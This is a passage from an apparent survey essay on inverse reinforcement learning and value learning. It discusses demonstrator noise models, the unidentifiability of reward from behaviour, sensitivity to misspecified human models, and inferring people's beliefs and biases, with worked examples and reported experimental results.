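The objection to picking arbitrarily seems too strong. If neither option is better by the woman's own values, a machine that picks either one has not gone against them. People make such choices without pretending to have found a common measure. But a series of arbitrary choices can leave her worse off. A machine could trade the job with the raise for staying at home, and then trade staying at home for the job without the raise. She does not rank the options in either trade, yet she ends up with the same job and no raise. A machine that keeps track of its earlier choices can avoid this. Asking a person is also less of a burden than Spizzirri suggests if the machine asks only about important choices on the frontier, although there may be a great many of those in a domain such as content moderation, where free expression and user safety conflict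 constantly.

IRL also has difficulty learning from recorded behaviour which options a person does not rank. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job and her family, and she takes the job. An algorithm that fits a single reward will treat her choice as evidence that the job was worth more to her. Given enough such choices, it will produce a rate of exchange between career and family whether or not she has one. An algorithm that keeps several rewards separate can represent the missing ranking, but her choice looks the same whether or not she ranks the options, so she would have to tell someone that neither had seemed better.

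## A demonstrator who is good at the task

A learner can treat people's choices as evidence of what they want only if it assumes something about how good they are at getting it. The first IRL algorithms assumed that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Under Ng and Russell's 2000 condition, if a careful driver brakes too late in one situation, the only rewards that fit are those that make braking late the best action there.

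Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm did not need a perfect driver, but it copied the driver's mistakes. According to Mindermann and Armstrong's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a 2006 method was the first to allow explicitly for suboptimal behaviour. It looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's policy does better than most others and falls short of the rest by as little as possible. A roboticist can also choose a skilled demonstrator and record again after a bad run, but nobody can do this for human values because there is no agreed expert to record.

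### Noisy competence

Most later methods assume that the demonstrator is competent but makes random errors. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the discounted reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a and then acting optimally. The number β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and when it is very high, the demonstrator almost always takes the best one.

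*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) cites Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL (2007) as an example of a method that uses this model. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward. It multiplies that prior by the probability that a demonstrator with that reward would have taken the recorded actions, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives a probability for every candidate, whereas Ng and Russell's method returned a single reward.

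Under this model, a mistake makes a reward function less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose braking late earns 3 less reward than braking in time, and β is 1. A driver with only these two options will brake late with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 5 per cent. One late stop is therefore mildly surprising under this reward function, and a few dozen timely stops outweigh it.

The maximum entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced to IRL in 2008, applies the same idea to whole paths:

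P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path)

In maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, equally good paths are equally likely, and a path worth 1 more than another is e times as likely, or about 2.7 times. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. The slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight is the demonstrator's average total of that feature minus the model's. At the best weights all these slopes are zero, so the model's average feature totals match the demonstrator's. "Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2004) also aimed to match these totals. The method is called maximum entropy because, of all the probability distributions over paths with these average totals, it uses the most random one. A later version for worlds with chance events, called maximum causal entropy, models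 the demonstrator as maximising expected reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

### What 73 per cent can mean

Suppose that a person chooses between A and B many times and picks A 73 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the odds of picking A are exp(β(R_A − R_B)), so

β(R_A − R_B) = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

If β is 1, A's reward is higher by 1. If β is 5, the person chooses more reliably, so A's reward is higher by only 0.2. If β is −1, the person tends to choose the worse option, and A's reward is lower by 1. All three explanations predict the same choices. More choices of this kind would give a more exact estimate of the 73 per cent, but they could not determine β and the difference in reward separately.

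Mistaking a β of 1 for 5, or the reverse, does little harm, because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same factor. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner which assumes the wrong positive β still ranks every policy correctly, and that no other error in the Boltzmann model has this guarantee. It doesn't cover a learner that gets the sign of β wrong, or a person whose reliability varies from one decision to another.

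People are probably more reliable in some decisions than in others. Suppose someone has a β of 5 for lunches, which they choose every day, and 1 for pensions, which they rarely think about. If they pick the better of two options 73 per cent of the time in both cases, a learner that uses one β for both will infer that the two choices matter equally, although the difference between the pensions is worth five times as much to this person.

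### Mistakes that repeat

Random errors are manageable because they are spread across different actions. Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for when a Boltzmann learner finds a reward with the right optimal policies. In every state, the demonstrator must take every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. The errors can otherwise follow any pattern. The condition fails when someone makes the same mistake more often than not.

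Suppose a woman wants to eat less sugar and values fruit 1 unit more than cake, but picks cake 73 per cent of the time. A learner with β set to 1 compares two hypotheses, that she values cake more by 1 unit and that she values fruit more by 1 unit, starting with even odds. Each cake she picks multiplies the odds in favour of cake by e, and each fruit divides them by e. As she makes more choices, the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis grow, from e⁴, or about 55 to 1, after seven cakes and three fruits to about 10²⁰ to 1 after 73 cakes and 27 fruits.

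Adding a specific bias to the model helps only if it is the right bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributes this behaviour to a bias towards immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. The paper notes that a helpful machine with this belief might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

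### Doing better than the demonstrator

One response is to make the model of the person more accurate until it predicts the cake, the late nights and everything else the person does. Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argues that accuracy alone cannot solve the problem. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem, and considers it far from solved.

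If the learned reward only has to let a machine match an expert, predicting the expert perfectly is enough. But many of the uses people hope for require better decisions than any available human makes. A machine that predicts the woman perfectly and acts on the prediction will serve her cake 73 per cent of the time. To do better, it has to know which of her choices were mistakes. Christiano regards the model of her mistakes as the main part of the problem, because it determines which parts of her behaviour the machine should keep. Prediction can't supply this model, because describing her as a weak-willed fruit lover can be just as accurate as describing her as an erratic cake lover.

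Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, where people are roughly rational. He doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that people are rational agents with some noise added. A principled answer to what the human brain optimises might be reproductive success, which people would not want a machine to pursue for them.

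Syed and Schapire showed in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) that a learner can sometimes beat its demonstrator, and their method shows what this requires. Like Abbeel and Ng, they used a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They also assumed that they knew the sign of every feature's effect, so that they could define each feature to make more of it better. The weights are then non-negative, and they can be scaled to add up to one. The learner looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage:

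maximise over policies π the smallest value, over all permitted weights w, of w·(μ(π) − μ_E)

A policy that copies the demonstrator has the same feature totals, so it scores the same as the demonstrator whatever the weights are. The best policy therefore never does worse than the demonstrator. In an invented example, a driver scores 0.5 for speed, 0.9 for keeping clear of other cars and 0.8 for staying on the road. Another policy scores 0.6, 1.0 and 0.9. It is better by 0.1 under every permitted set of weights, so the learner can adopt it without knowing the driver's weights.

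Without the assumption about signs, the same policy might be worse, because the driver might enjoy hitting cars. One of Abbeel and Ng's drivers hit them on purpose. The signs determine which departures from the driver's behaviour count as improvements, and Christiano says that this information has to come from somewhere. An engineer can supply the signs for speed and collisions, but they are much harder to specify for human values, since more candour or more risk is good in some situations and bad in others. Even when the signs are known, they don't determine which behaviour is better if each alternative gains on one feature by losing on another, and the guaranteed advantage is then zero.

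### Rival explanations of the same behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong proved a theorem about this difficulty. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. As in Christiano's version, the learner already knows the whole policy and how the world works, so further observation cannot help.

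Their first result is that every reward function fits every policy. The one-line proof pairs the reward with a planner that produces the policy whatever reward it receives. They then add an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show how serious this ignorance is. Whatever a machine does, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible under some reward it can't rule out.

The planner in that proof is a strange one, and most people would reject it as a description of a person. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore asked whether a preference for simple explanations would reject it too. They constructed several rivals to the reasonable explanation of any behaviour. For a man who smokes and tells his friends that he wishes he didn't, the explanations look like this:

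| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues health, but gives in to cravings | Health is good | He smokes against his own wishes |
| Produces his behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | He wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to smoke and to complain about it, and succeeds perfectly |
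| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always does the worst thing |
| The first planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | Health is bad | He wants to be ill, and fails whenever he looks after himself |

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The second, third and fourth pairs in the table need only a few lines of code on top of the policy, so they are close to the minimum. The fifth pair adds only two minus signs to the first. Preferring simpler explanations can still rule out needlessly elaborate ones, such as one that credits the smoker with a hundred motives that cancel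 out, but it barely distinguishes what he wants from the exact opposite.

The last step is to show that the reasonable pair is more complicated than its rivals, which Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture but do not prove. A reasonable account of someone's biases is very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of the effect for each person and product. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. The chosen account therefore contains information about whoever chose it that cannot be inferred from the behaviour alone.

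The conclusion depends on the conjecture that the reasonable pair is not the simplest, and it does so more than the theorem's usual summary suggests. The proofs show only that the degenerate pairs are at most a small constant more complex than the simplest pair. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a gap of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. If the reasonable pair were the simplest, even a small gap could therefore be enough to select it. The conjecture seems likely to be right, since explaining a person's biases takes more information than recording their effects. The result also depends on the computer language, and Mindermann and Armstrong note that a contrived one could encode the reasonable pair as a single 0.

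They conclude that a learner needs beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that no observation of behaviour can supply these beliefs, which they call normative assumptions. They point out that people judge one another's wishes and lapses all the time and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

Quite weak assumptions eliminate some of the rivals. If people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can rule out that the smoker hates everything he does or that he wants to be ill. The same assumption does not eliminate the third pair in the table, which makes him perfectly rational. Rejecting that pair requires an assumption about rewards, for example that people mostly care about outcomes and do not value each of their actions for its own sake. It is unclear how many such assumptions would be enough,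 or whether people would agree on them.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tested how well a learner could infer rewards with a few such assumptions. Their learner modeled the demonstrator's planning with a neural network, so nobody had to specify a bias in advance. Both versions of the method assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. The first also received the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, learned the planner from those, and then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. The second received no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

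The demonstrators were twelve programs moving around small grids. Each grid had seven cells that carried a reward or a penalty. One program was optimal, and five had systematic biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or underestimating the risk of slipping. The other six were noisy versions of these. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would collect by pursuing it. The table gives some of their results. "Tempted" is a demonstrator that sets out for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way.

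| Demonstrator | Learner assumes optimality | Learner assumes Boltzmann noise | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned without rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Tempted | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Tempted, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
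| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. The second version needed the assumption of near-optimality. When Shah and colleagues removed the initial training on an optimal agent, the average fell from 86.4 to 2.6 per cent, about as bad as one would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem.

The table also shows that a learner has to allow for noise and can do so easily. Random errors ruined the performance of the learner that assumed optimality, but the Boltzmann assumption brought the score for the noisy optimal demonstrator back to 90.7 per cent. Systematic biases did surprisingly little damage when there was no noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a biased demonstrator usually still ended up at the best cell, and a learner can do well on these grids by knowing only where that cell is.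 In most human decisions, systematic biases would do more damage.

Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about their results. A neural network only approximates good planning. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent, while the learned planners scored between 86 and 89. They concluded that the approximation lowered the score more than the flexibility raised it. This is true for the optimal demonstrator, but across all twelve demonstrators the same exact planner averaged only 71.9 per cent because it failed badly with noisy ones. Better network planners might close the gap with the optimal demonstrator. A harder problem for value learning is that one version of the method needs tasks where the true reward is already known, and both versions need people to have the same biases from task to task. Shah and colleagues call the assumption about biases a strong one, because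 people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

### How much a wrong model costs

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the learned reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) study which modelling errors still produce a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, or with the same ranking of all policies. They assume unlimited data, so their results describe errors that more demonstrations would not correct.

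| What the learner gets wrong | Effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimality, and the demonstrator is not optimal | No guarantee of any kind |
| Assumes Boltzmann noise with the wrong positive β | Ranking of all policies still correct |
| Assumes Boltzmann noise, and the errors have another pattern | Optimal policies still correct if the best action is always the most frequent |
| Assumes maximal causal entropy with the wrong weight on randomness | Ranking of all policies still correct |
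| Uses the wrong discount factor | No guarantee under any of these models |
| Uses the wrong transition probabilities | No guarantee under any of these models |

The result for the discount factor surprised Skalse and Abate, because researchers often choose this factor somewhat arbitrarily. The learner fails because it can't detect certain changes to the reward, and the discount factor determines which ones. Suppose a reward function gives an extra 90 for entering a café and takes away 10 for each later step spent there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the penalties add up to 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 90, which cancels the bonus for someone who stays. If the reward function also takes away 100 for leaving, the extras cancel for anyone who leaves too. They don't change anyone's behaviour, so a learner that assumes a γ of 0.9 may include them in its answer or leave them out.

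If the person's real discount factor is 0.99, the penalties add up to 990, and the extras make staying in the café worse by 900. A machine that used the learned reward to plan for this person could keep them out of a café they like.

The transition probabilities raise a similar problem. If a learner assumes that a ticket wins one time in ten, it cannot distinguish a reward of 10 for winning from a reward of 1 for buying the ticket, because both make the ticket worth 1. If the ticket actually wins one time in a hundred, the first reward makes it worth 0.1 and the second still makes it worth 1.

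In these results, a learned reward is correct only if it gives exactly the right optimal policies or ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate conceded that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct reward, but left the question open. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale that is zero exactly when both rank all policies the same way. They concluded that very mild errors in the model can still lead to very large errors in the reward.

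Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with an equally bleak result but reach a more hopeful conclusion. For any recording of continuous actions and any model of the demonstrator, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. They do this by altering the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the recording, and they argue that real people are unlikely to differ from the model in such a specific way.

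Hong and colleagues then look for a condition that excludes such cases. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most 2/c times the average difference between the model's behaviour and the demonstrator's, where c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the reward. Roughly, the assumption requires that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action more attractive again. They give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption, so it doesn't hold for every plausible demonstrator.

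The bound is also loose when the future matters a great deal. For a demonstrator who is more short-sighted than the model, Hong and colleagues limit the difference in behaviour to

2|A|R_max |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ and γ* are the discount factors of the model and the demonstrator. With five actions and rewards up to 1, discount factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give a limit of 5. Factors of 0.99 and 0.95, which are closer together, give 800. The guarantee holds in both cases, but the second says very little unless c is very large.

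The experiments gave better results than the bound guarantees. In three grid worlds, Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. The demonstrators could try to reach a goal, whose reward had to be inferred, or stop at a safer place worth 1. Small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, when the simulated pilots misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning to fly.

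Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the learner's model of the players step by step, from a near-optimal pilot to the trained imitation. The inferred reward improved as the model did, and no small error in the model caused a disastrous error in the reward.

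Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error. Two rewards can be numerically very close and still rank policies in opposite orders. For example, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for health are close, but a machine that maximises the second will try to make people ill. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one reward, which real data seldom do. They acknowledge both points as limitations.

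The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different problems. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown in the reward was the position of the landing pad, and the learner already knew that the player wanted to land on it. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to be any function of states and actions, and note that their negative results may not hold when it is restricted. For instance, if only one transition carries reward, a wrong discount factor no longer matters. A short list of hand-picked features therefore protects a robotics engineer against a poor model of the demonstrator as well as a shortage of data. A learner that must consider a much wider range of rewards gets less of this protection, so Hong and colleagues' experiments are weaker evidence about value learning than about robots.

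### Demonstrators who fail in different ways

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does away with the detailed model of how people err. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a number ε_k, the most by which that demonstrator's behaviour can fall short of the best possible under the true reward. The learner keeps every reward for which

(best achievable total) − (demonstrator k's total) ≤ ε_k

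holds for all the demonstrators at once. The errors can be random or systematic, provided that they cost no more than the declared amount.

The paper's main experiment uses a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 20 portals as shortcuts. Each demonstrator can use one portal and ignores the rest. The score measures how far the truly best behaviour falls short under the learned reward, so zero is perfect. With one demonstrator the score was 0.389, and with all 20 it fell to 0.043, although no demonstrator was better than the first. A maximum entropy learner's score barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most demonstrators ignored any given portal.

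A second experiment used a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy learner averaged 32 per cent, worse than guessing.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a learner can recover a good reward without a good demonstrator, but the method still depends on judgements about competence. If a declared ε is too small, the learner may discard the true reward. If it is too large, the demonstrator's behaviour rules out few rewards. When nobody knows the right values, the paper recommends starting with large ones and lowering them while checking performance on a validation test, which requires someone to know what good performance looks like. The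 learner then picks the remaining reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy that someone has judged to be much worse. These judgements are normative assumptions in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, although they are simpler to state than a full theory of human bias.

Both experiments showed an improvement because the demonstrators made different mistakes. Each portal had one demonstrator who knew it, and each tool had one who could use it. When every demonstrator makes the same mistake, as people often do when they underestimate how long a job will take, none of them shows the learner what the others are missing.

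## A known world and a clean record of what was done

An IRL algorithm learns little, even from a perfect demonstrator, unless it has a record of what the demonstrator did and a way to predict what other actions would have led to. Robotics engineers can usually provide both. If someone demonstrates how to park a car, an engineer can log every signal to the steering wheel and brakes, and use a simulator to compute where other signals would have taken the car. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual assumption that the learner has a perfect model of the demonstrator's MDP, except for the reward.

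This starting point gives the learner four kinds of help, all of which enter the Boltzmann formula, P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a)). A log of what the demonstrator did supplies the state s and the action a. To compute Q*, the learner needs the transition probabilities and a solver, a program that finds the best policy for any candidate reward. The learner then uses its own Q* to predict the demonstrator's choice, which makes sense only if the demonstrator sees the same state and has the same beliefs about where each action leads.

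Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm needs a log of the driving, the transition probabilities and a solver, but it can copy the driving even if the driver's beliefs about the car don't match the model. If a driver mistakenly believes that the brakes are weak and stays far behind other cars, the learned policy will stay far behind too. But anyone who reads the reward weights as the driver's wishes will wrongly conclude that the driver likes large gaps.

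### Unknown rules and missing stretches

Transition probabilities are the easiest of the four to replace. Cao and colleagues note that an observer can estimate them from a long enough log of states and actions, for example by counting how often each action led to each next state. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013) also treats the environment as unknown, but relies on a log of every state and action. Counting can't be used to estimate the effects of actions that nobody takes. A log of careful drivers contains no example of a car leaving a mountain road at speed, so the learner would need a simulator to predict what happens next.

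Simulators are harder to build when the world contains other people. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018), a study of online-game players, notes that most IRL algorithms need either the game's dynamics or the player's policy, and that both are hard to obtain in a large game full of human players. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a further computational burden in the usual procedure, where the learner has to recompute how an agent would behave every time it adjusts the reward.

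Arora and colleagues study how to learn from a record with gaps. Their robot has to slip past other robots on patrol, but it watches from a fixed position and can see only part of their route. It guesses reward weights and calculates from them how likely each possible path through the hidden stretch is. It then averages the features over those paths, fits new weights and repeats. The robot runs this process several times from random starting weights because any one run can settle on a poor answer. The method can fill the gaps only because the robot already has a map of the building and a description of how the patrol robots can move.

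### Two pilots on video

Value learning would have to use messier records. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans note that IRL looks attractive partly because so much data already exists, including Facebook's logs, YouTube videos, history books and literature. Web logs come closest to what an engineer would record, since a website can store what the page displayed and every click and scroll that followed. But these logs leave out people who seldom use computers and contain little evidence about preferences for physical activities.

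Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a video of two pilots flying a plane. Each frame shows only part of the situation, and the film often jumps forward in time. The video comes without transition probabilities or labels for the pilots' actions, and some actions, such as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the other pilot, are easy to miss. A program would have to infer all this before IRL could begin. A novel poses similar problems. It may state a character's motives outright, but actions in the story may have effects they would never have in the real world.

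Programs are getting better at labelling actions. An inverse dynamics model predicts which action led from one view of a scene to the next. According to *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), turning video into robot actions generally requires training on videos paired with the actions taken. A system called ASH trained an inverse dynamics model on its own play in games such as Pokémon and Zelda, then used it to label gameplay videos from the internet. The paper's own system, Mirror, learns from video and self-play without any action labels. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) presents a method that trains models to act from expert video alone, using the order of the frames as a measure of progress. This works when an expert is steadily getting closer to a goal, but most people aren't doing that most of the time.

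In a video game, the software fixes the list of possible actions, so a program only has to work out which one the player chose. It is harder to decide what counts as an action for the pilots. Suppose someone attacks one of them and he hits back by reflex. If the blow counts as an action, IRL will treat it as evidence that he preferred hitting the attacker to anything else he could have done. But the blow may be more like a blink, in which case it may reveal nothing about what he values.

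A philosopher or neuroscientist might try to settle this by studying the mental processes that led to the blow, but the video doesn't show them. Steinhardt and Evans therefore argue that any ready-made program for recognising actions builds in contentious assumptions about how values relate to behaviour. IRL cannot correct these assumptions, because its data don't include the processes that connect values to behaviour. Copying the pilot's policy without inferring a reward does not avoid the problem, since the copying program also has to recognise his actions.

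### Which events count as actions

Cohen raised the same difficulty in *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal for a learner that does not assume a small, tidy MDP. He notes that IRL papers often leave open how the learner turns raw observations into a record of human actions, and how it knows which actions were available. In his experience, people describe IRL as if it needed only a stronger reinforcement learning algorithm and an add-on that identifies actions in a video feed. He had not seen anyone warn that the add-on might jeopardise the whole approach.

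A woman at a bus stop shivers, checks her phone, coughs and lets a bus go by. The physical record does not show which of these events she chose. The learner also needs to know what else she could have done, because a choice is evidence only in comparison with the alternatives. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a learner assumes people have an ability they lack, it may infer that they strongly value not using it.

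Suppose a man in a wheelchair eats lunch in the staff canteen for 20 days because the restaurant opposite has steps at the door. His lunches are no evidence about which of the two he prefers. But if the Boltzmann learner from the cake example has a model of the world in which he can enter the restaurant, the 20 lunches bring its odds that he prefers the canteen to almost 500 million to one.

A graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, replied that people who had worked there for a year would not call IRL nearly complete. The student also objected to Cohen's method of asking how an ideal Bayesian reasoner would behave under a proposal. Cohen argued that any competent machine's beliefs must come close to the ideal reasoner's, so a flaw in the ideal version would probably appear in the real one, where it would be harder to spot. The student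 answered that real systems would look nothing like this, and that it is a mistake to divide an agent into goals, a world model and planning. When Cohen pointed out that IRL makes the same division, the student allowed that Cohen's argument might plausibly apply to IRL. Recognising actions is difficult whoever is right about ideal reasoners.

### Beliefs that look like preferences

Even a complete log of actions does not record what the person believed. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes this person knew about the closure might infer that they wanted a walk. A learner that observes key presses might infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords intends to reset them repeatedly.

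These errors arise because people act on how likely they think each outcome is. Suppose a woman buys a pill whose price and inconvenience together reduce her reward by 1 unit. If she believes it works half the time, her purchase shows only that a cure is worth more than 2 to her. If the pill really works one time in a hundred and the learner assumes she knows this, it will conclude that a cure is worth more than 100. A machine acting on that figure might make large sacrifices to cure her. If the pill never works, no value for a cure explains the purchase, and the learner has to find another motive, such as wanting the side effects. Steinhardt and Evans note that people do sometimes take a drug for its side effects, so the learner can't dismiss this.

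*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) assumes that agents act optimally according to their own model of the task, which may be wrong. The paper notes that inferring both this model and the agent's costs is, in general, ill-posed. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem also covers this case, because a person's beliefs are part of the planner that turns their reward into behaviour.

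### One walk, three explanations

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that accounts for false beliefs and temptation alongside preferences. They tested it on a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. An agent called Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café but turns off at one doughnut shop and eats there, although the other branch is closer to her starting point.

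| Explanation | What Alice wants | How a machine could help her |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Doughnuts from the farther branch, which she likes better | Take her to that branch |
| Ignorance | Doughnuts from either branch, but she doesn't know the nearer one is open | Tell her about the nearer branch |
| Temptation | A meal at the café, but she gives in on the way | Suggest a route that avoids doughnuts |

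Evans and colleagues model temptation by dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures the person's impatience. As an illustration, suppose that k is 1, doughnuts are worth 10 to Alice and the café is worth 24. The nearer doughnut branch is 2 steps away, the farther branch 3 and the café 5. At the start, the nearer branch is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, the farther branch 10/4 = 2.5 and the café 24/6 = 4, so she heads for the café. At the door of the farther branch, doughnuts are worth 10 and the café, now 2 steps away, is worth 24/3 = 8, so she goes in. A person who could foresee this might take a longer route to the café.

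The learner assigns a probability to each combination of rewards, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error, based on how well that combination predicts Alice's walk. When Evans and colleagues assumed that Alice knew the area and that the branches were identical, the learner found two explanations. Either she behaved very erratically, or she was tempted and valued the café more than doughnuts, but not by too much.

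Without that assumption, the learner rated ignorance and a preference for one branch as more likely explanations than temptation. Temptation produces this walk only for a narrow range of values. With the numbers above, the café must be worth more than 20 for Alice to pass up the nearer branch and less than 30 for her to give in at the farther one. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain Alice's walk and 40 to explain a detour to the café. For both walks, people and the learner agreed on the three most likely types of explanation.

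In the last experiment, the same person chose doughnuts twice and took the detour to the café once. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café. A learner that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent said the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 points either side, so this is consistent with an even split. An even split would still be evidence against the rule that people value most what they choose most often, which would favour doughnuts.

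The experiment showed that the learner's inferences from simple behaviour roughly match people's. It did not show that the learner had found anyone's real preferences, because Alice is fictional. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than people's judgements.

### Recovering a player's mistaken physics

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, reversed the usual problem. Their method takes the reward as known for a set of practice tasks and looks for the transition probabilities that the user seems to believe in. It chooses actions' values Q and believed transitions T together, so that the user's recorded actions become as likely as possible while the two stay consistent:

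Q(s, a) = the average, over next states s′ drawn from T, of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

Here V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. Once the learner has T, it can use T to interpret the user's actions in tasks whose reward is unknown.

One practice task isn't enough to infer what the user believes the buttons do. If the user is trying to reach a particular square, a belief that every button leads there would explain any sequence of presses. Practice tasks with different goals rule out that explanation, because the same belief about the buttons has to explain the user's behaviour in all of them.

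Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users in a grid of 49 squares. In the reward-learning test, the user was wrong about what the direction buttons did, so pressing "left" might move them down. Ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL, which assumed the user understood the buttons, failed to learn the reward. It succeeded when the researchers gave it the beliefs their method had inferred. A rival method that inferred the reward and the beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

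They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues used this inference to build an assistant that worked out, for each key press, where the player expected the craft to go and chose the thruster that would take it there.

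Players with the assistant landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (F = 109.58 and 126.33, p < 0.0001 for both). Their actions per minute rose from 18 to 84, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Reddy and colleagues take this success as a sign that the inferred beliefs were accurate, but it is stronger evidence that the assistant helped. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would also help a player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly. The models of players' beliefs were also simple, with at most seven parameters in continuous tasks.

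The need for known rewards is a more serious limit for value learning. A researcher can tell a player where to land, but giving people a known goal is much harder in a study of their beliefs about medicine or politics, because they bring their own values to the task.

### Predicting choices when the goal is known

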